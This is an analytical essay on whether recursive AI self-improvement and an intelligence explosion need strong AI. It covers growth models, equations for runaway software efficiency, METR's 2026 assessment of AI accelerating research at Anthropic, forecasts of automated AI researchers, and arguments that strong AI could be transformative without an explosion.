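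Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that strong AI exists and that computing power can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that machines may never take over much of the work people now do, because future growth may not depend on it.

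Even when a machine can do a job, people may have no good reason to use it. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post, gives the example of doormen, whom expensive buildings still employ although automatic doors are common. Growth depends on what people actually use machines for, so an economy could escape its bottlenecks without automating every human job.

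Restrepo's model also allows for strong AI without explosive growth. Once machines have taken over the bottleneck work, output grows with computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), discussing his paper, describe this as decoupling growth from human labour. If computing power grew at a steady rate, output would too.

Epoch AI, a research group, published a model called GATE in 2025 that links automation to investment in computing power. Jones and Tonetti include Epoch AI's 2025 work among studies that highlight explosive growth when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

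Even full automation might not show up as faster growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, points out that GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose machines made 50% more of every existing product each year, but people spent only 5% of their money on those products and the rest on new ones whose quantity grew by 1% a year. GDP would grow by less than 3.5% a year.

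### How full automation differs from strong AI

In one respect, full automation requires more than strong AI, which covers only cognitive tasks. An economy also needs physical work, such as rewiring buildings and lifting patients. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of machines doing cognitive work worth a third of GDP with unlimited productivity while nothing else changes. Output would rise by less than a fifth if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, and by half if it were 0.5.

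Strong AI would cause runaway growth in such an economy only if it also led to machines that could do the physical work. Aghion and colleagues include a case where this happens because a superintelligence finds ways to speed up innovation in physical tasks. They add that the laws of nature might still limit that innovation. For example, power stations have a maximum efficiency that no amount of intelligence can raise.

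These models measure automation by how many tasks machines do, regardless of how many machines it takes. Full automation therefore may not require general intelligence, since a thousand narrow systems could in principle automate as much as one general system. Combine harvesters and welding robots took over their tasks without general intelligence.

The list of tasks, however, keeps changing. Nordhaus describes a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones, such as programming in a new computer language. If engineers had to design another narrow system for every new task, their work would become the bottleneck. To avoid this, the machines would have to learn new tasks without an engineer's help. A collection of systems that could do this and all existing cognitive work would meet the definition of strong AI, even if no single system did.

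## Whether AI research can accelerate explosively without strong AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) centers on a collection of separate AI systems that keeps extending itself to new tasks. Eric Drexler, who wrote it, is an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. He expected AI to develop as many services, each doing one bounded job, with no single general agent behind them. One of those jobs would be developing new AI services. If he was right, an intelligence explosion could begin in AI research while every system involved was still narrow.

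### Drexler's services

Drexler treated AI development as a set of jobs that engineers could automate one at a time. One system might clean training data, another might propose network designs, and others might write the training code and test the result. None of them would need to understand the whole project or rewrite itself. Walsh's point that a speech recogniser doesn't learn to improve its own learning algorithm would not matter, because a different system would improve it. Better tools would help build better tools, and progress would speed up as people automated more jobs. Drexler considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

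A collection of services that could do nearly any cognitive task would already count as strong AI. His scenario therefore refutes the second claim only if the explosion starts earlier, when the services can do AI research but cannot, say, run a school or negotiate a treaty.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would outperform AI tools. A system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn faster than one that waits for instructions. Companies would also have a commercial reason to let it act without waiting for a person.

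The division of labour is another difficulty, because someone has to decide which jobs are worth doing and whether a disappointing result means a bad idea or a bug in the code. Those decisions are hard to turn into a bounded job. If people keep making them, people become the bottleneck. A machine that made them well across a whole research programme might need most of the abilities of a human researcher.

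Developers have also found that one large model can do many jobs that once needed separate systems, so today's AI fits Drexler's picture better in how people use it than in how they build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers running several coding agents at once. The agents carry out well-defined tasks, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This division of labour resembles Drexler's bounded services, but the same model can debug a training run in one session and draft a contract in the next. Because the model isn't narrow, this is not a clear counterexample to the claim that explosive acceleration requires strong AI.

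### The condition for a runaway

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model what happens once AI systems can do AI research as well as people can. Ord sets out the core of the model, which starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have different meanings from those in the economy-wide models:

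- A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power produces.
- Ȧ is the rate at which A improves.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. It is above 0.

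If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much computing power they have and how efficiently they use it. With C for the computing power devoted to research,

L = CA

Putting this into the first equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, efficiency runs away when the exponent on A is above 1:

1 + λ − β > 1

This is the same as λ > β, or λ/β > 1. Better software provides more AI labour, which improves the software again, and the condition holds when this gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

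The table shows three cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| λ | λ/β | Time for the second doubling | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |

In the last case, efficiency passes every finite level within eight years, but in the first, progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the research.

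A system that could do AI research and nothing else would satisfy the condition, so in this model a runaway doesn't need strong AI. But the model assumes that machines do all of the research. While people still do an essential part of it, they can slow down the rest, just as a bottleneck task can in the wider economy.

In the basic model of *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020), people design AI until it reaches the human level, and it improves exponentially during that time. After that, AI designs AI and improves faster than exponentially. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, it reaches the human level in about ten years, and the finite-time singularity comes a little over two years later.

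Kendiukhov adds that the runaway could start sooner, because AI that is less generally intelligent than people might still be better at developing AI, alone or in partnership with them. His evidence for partnership includes human-computer chess teams, whose advantage shrank as the programs improved. He measures AI by processor performance, which is a poor guide to intelligence, so his dates are only illustrations, but the possibility of an early start doesn't depend on them.

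### Estimates of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), looked for evidence of whether λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from historical records by comparing the growth in research effort with the fall in the computing power needed for the same result.

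Eth and Davidson took much of their evidence from Epoch AI. The estimate for computer vision was about 1.4, which would be enough for a runaway. For the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep detailed records of their tests, it was about 0.8, which would not be enough. Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought there was about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

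A range that wide includes both progress that slows down and progress that accelerates explosively. The estimates also describe research by people, whose computing power was growing along with their numbers, so some of the gains attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed about the same.

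In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is well below 1, most of the extra AI researchers will be waiting for experiments to finish.

The two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first used total research computing power and found an elasticity of about 2.6. The second accounted for the growing size of leading models, which makes full-scale experiments need more computing power each year, and found an elasticity of about −0.1. Since the elasticity can't be negative, that amounts to zero, or no substitution. The data cover only four companies, so it is hard to choose between the two versions. The answer may depend on whether researchers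 can learn what they need from small experiments.

A shortage of chips would not show that an explosion needs strong AI, because a machine with every human ability would also have to wait for its experiments to run. It might choose better experiments, but so might a system that was good only at AI research.

### How short each round can get

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Ord finds that the time each step takes matters more than the size of the gain. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. Rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, but improving that software alone would probably soon stop helping.

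Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Ord proves that there is a finite-time singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and gains that shrink as 1/n are enough for a singularity because they still add up without limit.

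Solomonoff's doublings take two years, then one year, then six months and so on. They meet both conditions, and speed passes every finite level within four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unchanged and take three years and nine months in total. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is sixteenfold growth a year. At the end of the fourth year, the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start.

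Sixteenfold growth a year is still extraordinary. A floor on the generation time rules out a finite-time singularity, but not an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. Ord thinks growth could speed up while AI shortened each generation, then continue exponentially at a much higher rate, and level off as it approached some limit. He also warns that just making AI research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

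### Runaway efficiency without general ability

Even a completed finite-time singularity need not produce a machine that matches people at everything, because, as Ord points out, efficiency could grow explosively while other abilities lagged. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a computer can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. This works well for mathematics and programming but is harder to apply where nobody can write down a reliable way to grade answers. In those areas, even unlimited computing power might not be enough.

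He calls the efficiency version a labour explosion because it produces more AI work rather than a cleverer worker. The extra work could still transform technology if it included designing chips and proving theorems. But if the systems only did the same kind of research faster and more cheaply, it would be a weak example of an intelligence explosion. To refute the second claim in the stronger sense of that term, the systems would also have to get better at designing their successors while still falling short of people on many other tasks. The equations allow this, but they can't show that any real system would develop so unevenly.

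They also make it hard to recognise an explosion while it is happening. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% can look like the start of a runaway, but if it kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential and still never reach a singularity in finite time. Whether a process runs away depends on its returns at every later level, and measurements cover only the levels it has already passed. Ord still counts high returns as evidence for an explosion and low returns as evidence against one, but neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about the future.

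### The acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

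The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The gap might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

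*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR's staff were also very unsure how to interpret some of it. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement informed partly by unpublished evidence.

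A lasting acceleration in ability would be stronger evidence of feedback than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the introduction of its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores do make a single jump less likely, but a year of data is not much to extrapolate from.

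Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If the two had contributed equally, doubling the overall pace through software alone would require software to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.
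2. Software progress itself needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase needed today is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which would be worth much more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. Her calculation depends on an assumption about how labour and computing power combine, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle. If she is right, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, because limited computing power and diminishing returns already cancel most of the benefit.

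Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its safety policy. The company meets it if overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings suggested that the company already had.

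METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered Anthropic's models as of mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### What the systems can do in research

METR also measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

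The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

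Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

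AI systems did worse on those of METR's newer tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and that its own researchers scored them and considered none useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so the systems are weak at work that an intelligence explosion would need.

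OpenAI found a similar unevenness among its own researchers' tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report. Agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

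Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this data and some from Google to argue that forecasters overestimate AI. He compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR's measurements imply for the same models. The implied length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Tests favour tasks with clear answers, but real research is messier.

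His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, and he considers that Anthropic may be far ahead. Some of the tasks in the companies' data may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour time horizon can do any 27-hour job in a laboratory.

AI agents can accelerate research even if their abilities are uneven. Agents that fail at half of the longer tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if failures are easy to spot and people can run many attempts at once. Replacing the researchers altogether is much harder, because something else would then have to spot the failures.

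### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already been looking for better evidence than time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what time horizon would mean programming was fully automated, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to measure how many times as fast software engineers work with AI, and to extrapolate the growth of the amount above 1. For example, if engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, repeatedly doubling the extra 0.5 would bring them to 2, 3 and then 5 times.

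METR's assessment sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In November, they calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier story of a rapid intelligence explosion. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

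OpenAI's own target is more cautious. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It wrote in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The revised forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate, which relies on evidence the public can't see. They also assume that the acceleration will continue, which past data can't guarantee. But METR's finding gives us a much better reason to take an explosion seriously than Good had in 1965, because the feedback has begun in at least one company and has made a measurable difference.

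### Whether strong AI is behind the acceleration

The systems speeding up AI research are too general for Drexler's description, but the public evidence suggests that they are not strong AI. They can attempt almost any task on a computer, yet they have trouble with parts of AI research, including designing useful evaluations and some of the core programming. At OpenAI, people still choose the research directions and decide which results to believe. To match people on nearly all cognitive tasks, the systems would have to close these gaps and many outside research, though some researchers hold that general intelligence has already arrived. This judgement could be wrong for the strongest systems, because the best unreleased models may have fewer gaps and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's.

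If it is right, AI below the level of strong AI can roughly double the pace of progress at a leading company. That would refute the view that recursive self-improvement cannot start without strong AI. It would not yet refute the second claim, because a doubling with people in charge is not an intelligence explosion. The acceleration could level off once AI has taken over the tasks that are easy to check, with judgement becoming the bottleneck.

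An explosion without strong AI would require machines to take over that judgement in AI research while remaining clearly worse than people at many other kinds of thinking. This is possible, since companies train their models hardest on the work that improves the next model. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to plan projects, explain results, learn new methods and work out why something failed, and most intellectual jobs use the same skills. It might also be able to quickly train a successor in the skills it still lacked.

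The AI Futures Project treats a superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks as separate milestones. It expects the superhuman researcher in 2027 and gives the broader AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. On that schedule, research could begin to accelerate explosively before strong AI existed, though perhaps only months before, and people could still disagree about which came first.

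## The argument that strong AI would matter without an explosion

The acceleration in AI research could fade before it becomes an explosion. Machines might then reach strong AI and improve only slowly afterwards. The third claim is about this possibility, and several people expected a similar scenario years before there was any acceleration to measure.

### Intelligent machines without a runaway

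In 2008 IEEE Spectrum asked a group of well-known technologists, including Jeff Hawkins, whether they believed in a coming singularity. Hawkins founded Palm Computing and later a company that models its software on the brain's neocortex. According to Andy Ross's condensed copy of the report, he answered that an exponential increase in intelligence, with machines designing machines, would never happen. He thought intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not only on a brain's size or algorithms. He added that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, so it always meets a limit.

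Hawkins still expected machines to be creative and use language. He thought people would build some that were more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but with "no runaway growth in intelligence". *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, quotes his prediction that there would be "no single godlike intelligent machine", then groups him with people who see intelligence as a matter of narrow technical problems. But in IEEE Spectrum he described something close to strong AI, spread over many different machines.

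Hawkins's point about training is weakened by the ease of copying machines. Each new surgeon has to train for a decade, but the owner of a trained machine can copy it, so training may slow down the first machine of each kind but not the copies. Hawkins knew this. Montana State University's *Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on his book about intelligence, lists ease of copying, along with speed and capacity, among the things that could make intelligent machines disruptive.

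Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who proposed smart contracts, also expected useful AI without an intelligence explosion. He accepted that computers help to design their successors, as they have since the first design software, and that this might speed up economic growth. But he expected each burst of growth to follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening as it neared physical limits. He also thought that specialised machines would outcompete general ones, because a modern economy depends on specialists.

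The prediction about specialised machines has held up poorly, since developers now use one large model for jobs that once needed separate systems. The S-curve argument is harder to dismiss. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's answer that each technology levels off but the next one takes over, so technology as a whole climbs "a cascade of S-curves". This requires a successor every time, which nothing guarantees. But we can know that a curve will flatten without knowing how high it will get first. Steam power changed how people worked, travelled and fought before it levelled off.

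Walsh is the most cautious of the three about the effects. He wrote that if people have to do the painful work of programming superhuman machines themselves, the impact on the economy and society may be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predict. He still expected large effects on the nature of work and on war. But he argued that even quite limited AI would be enough to change war, so that example doesn't show that strong AI in particular would matter.

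### Measuring AI by its effects

"A large effect" could mean anything from a better spreadsheet to a new kind of civilisation. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fix a standard. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI counts if it fits any of these descriptions:

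- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

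A machine could fit any of these without improving its own design or being general. Karnofsky's examples include a system that speeds up a few very important areas of science while remaining limited in others. He wanted a term that covered such cases because their benefits and dangers might differ from those of superintelligence and still be enormous.

He thought AGI would probably fit the second description, which is close to what the third claim requires. The condition about cost matters because a machine that could do any office job for ten times the salary would meet the standard for strong AI and change very little. Many of the jobs are also physical, so the machine would need robots, or enough skill to design them.

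Including narrow systems also creates a difficulty for the third claim. If narrow AI can transform society by itself, society might change as much without strong AI as with it. The best answer is that narrow AI has to succeed in exactly the right field, whereas affordable strong AI could attempt every field.

People soon began to use Karnofsky's term loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) criticizes this inconsistency, since some writers meant a change on the scale of electricity and others meant something more drastic. Open Philanthropy published a note stressing that it meant a change of "extremely large magnitude", not what others call a fourth industrial revolution.

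In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed three levels of change that AI could bring. Narrowly transformative AI would change one important area, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would change life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that even a motivated group could not undo it with the knowledge and resources available. For instance, nobody could abolish electricity now without a catastrophic loss of life.

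Only the top level matches Karnofsky's definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a good reason to keep it separate. They plot world output and war-making capacity over about 4,000 years, and the Industrial Revolution stands out in both. No other single wave of technology, including those that brought railways, electricity and computers, had such a broad effect. AI as important as any of those would be extremely useful but not transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

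### What steady growth can do

Growth can reach that level without running away. The table compares three economies that each start with an output of 1. In the third, growth is 2% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year after.

| Growth | Output after 20 years | Output after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 45 |
| 2% at first, rising by one point a year | 8.6 | About 2,000 |

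The second economy grows quickly but at a constant rate, so there is no explosion. It doubles about every seven years, while Hanson's economy of brain emulations would double every month. Yet in 20 years the second economy grows almost sevenfold, which would take the first economy 96 years.

China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades after 1980, and daily life there changed enormously. China was mostly catching up with techniques that other countries already had, so its record doesn't show that the richest countries could grow so fast. During the Industrial Revolution, British output per person grew by well under 1% a year for most of the period from 1760 to 1830, but the revolution was transformative because the growth continued and spread.

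The arithmetic shows that large changes don't require an explosion, but not that strong AI would produce 10% growth. That depends on how the machines would raise output, and people who expect large effects disagree about this.

### Decades of science in a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the biggest effects to come through science. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and it would be well above the minimum for strong AI.

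Amodei doesn't think such machines would remake the world in seconds or days, because progress requires more than intelligence. Cells take time to divide, and particle physicists are limited by the data that accelerators produce. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only a little further ahead. Laws and habits delay things that are technically possible, including clinical trials and new infrastructure, and physics sets absolute limits. He expects these obstacles to dominate at first, but thinks intelligence would make it possible to get around many of them over time, for instance through experiments that yield more information per attempt.

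Amodei forecasts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds back many such discoveries more than a shortage of equipment does, and that far more talent could speed them up tenfold. He doesn't go as high as a hundredfold because some experiments have to be done in sequence, and each takes time.

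The argument is weakest where it infers future discoveries from past ones. CRISPR may have been possible to discover 25 years earlier, but that doesn't show how many other discoveries are within reach now. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy gives a reason to worry that they will get scarcer, and making discoveries ten times as fast would use them up sooner. Even so, if each calendar year brought five years of progress instead of ten, medicine would advance 50 years in a decade.

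Amodei's essay supports the third claim less directly than it first appears to, because the limits he describes apply mainly to what intelligence can achieve in the outside world. He doesn't argue that machine intelligence itself will stop growing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that AI might be only a year or two away from building its next generation autonomously. The world he describes changes gradually enough to follow, but an intelligence explosion may still take place inside the data centre.

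### Value from ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think Amodei and others put too much weight on research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that most of the economic benefit of AI would come from machines doing ordinary jobs. They cite official American estimates that private research and development added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. By that estimate, making research and development ten times as productive would add about 1.8 points, lifting growth from 2% to a little under 4%. Workers earn more than half of all income, so machines that multiplied the supply of labour could raise output far more.

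They add that research is harder to automate than it looks, because a scientist also handles equipment, supervises people, and keeps track of a project for months. Machines that can do all of that should be able to do most other jobs, so broad automation would probably be well under way before machines took over research completely.

The figure of 0.2 points understates research's contribution to growth because it leaves out publicly funded science and many of the benefits that one company's inventions bring to others. Much of the growth that statisticians credit to new machinery also depended on inventing that machinery. The evidence since 2025 on the argument about the order of events is mixed. AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic while people still did most ordinary jobs. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about AI replacing researchers, which hasn't happened there.

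Their argument supports the third claim because it doesn't require machines to discover anything. A company that could rent a competent AI accountant, engineer or administrator for a few dollars a day would produce more with the technology it already had. But full automation could also make output explode, so the argument doesn't predict gentle growth. Growth would be large but steady only if something else held it back, such as a bottleneck task or a slow supply of chips.

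### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption will slow AI's effects. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates four stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising institutions around them. Progress can be very fast at the first stage without speeding up the last. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to be slow, since mistakes there can do serious harm and somebody is legally responsible for them.

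The argument's main precedent is electric power. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood wherever the work required. That took about forty years, because new managers had to learn how to run such a factory and the old buildings had to wear out.

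Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change work a great deal over several decades, with more and more people employed to specify and supervise what AI systems do. This change would bring large benefits and would fall at the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, though later historians might move it to the top if it continued long enough.

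In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in *Asterisk* with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The two sides agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon. So their argument is mostly about the AI we are likely to have for some time, and they come close to accepting the third claim for strong AI itself.

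Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements like these are more about history and how technology changes over long periods than about the machines. That fits this dispute fairly well. Amodei is thinking of discoveries that were delayed by a lack of talent, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of factories that took decades to rearrange. Both things happened, but neither precedent involved a machine that could do the rearranging.

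### Whether such a world could last

All of these accounts face the objection that strong AI would lead to an explosion, perhaps within months. Strong AI could do AI research, and a company with one such machine could make as many copies as its chips will run and have them all work on better AI.

If a company with 1,000 researchers could run 100,000 copies of a machine that works as well as they do, its research labour would rise about a hundredfold. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, software would improve about ten times as fast from the first day, before any copy had made the next one better.

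If the objection is right, the third claim may still be true, but only of a situation that never occurs. Whether that situation would occur depends on what might stop the copies.

The reply that physical experiments take time is a good one where research needs cells, patients or particle accelerators, but much of AI research takes place inside computers. An experiment on a new training method needs chips and electricity and may take weeks, but it doesn't have to wait for slow biological processes such as aging. The reply therefore limits what the machines could do in the outside world, but does little to rule out an explosion in machine intelligence. It supports the claim that strong AI would be "transformative" on something like Amodei's timescale, whether or not there is an explosion.

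Computing power is limited. This constrains AI research, because the copies and their experiments compete for the same chips, but it also constrains everything else the copies could do. A million copies working at human speed would add only about 0.03% to a world workforce of some 3.6 billion. If strong AI were expensive to run, companies would save it for their hardest problems, and for years it might be merely useful. If a copy cost less than a salary, machines would spread as fast as factories could make chips, and the effect could become transformative over a few decades. However, one of the most valuable uses of scarce copies is to make AI cheaper to run, so a chip shortage looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier, unless software efficiency has limits of its own.

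The returns to AI research could well diminish too quickly to sustain an explosion, since existing estimates fall on both sides of the level one would need. If they did, even a hundredfold increase in research labour would cause only a temporary burst of progress.

This is the most promising reply, because it could hold indefinitely without anyone enforcing it. It also leaves room for very large effects. If discoveries were getting harder in every field, Amodei's compressed century would fall short, but Erdil and Barnett's argument would still hold, since putting machines into ordinary jobs doesn't depend on new discoveries. Physical work could still keep strong AI from being "transformative". In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, unlimited cognitive work alone raised output by half at most, which would be a large one-off gain but not one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. For a larger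 gain, strong AI would have to be good enough at designing robots, and people would have to build them.

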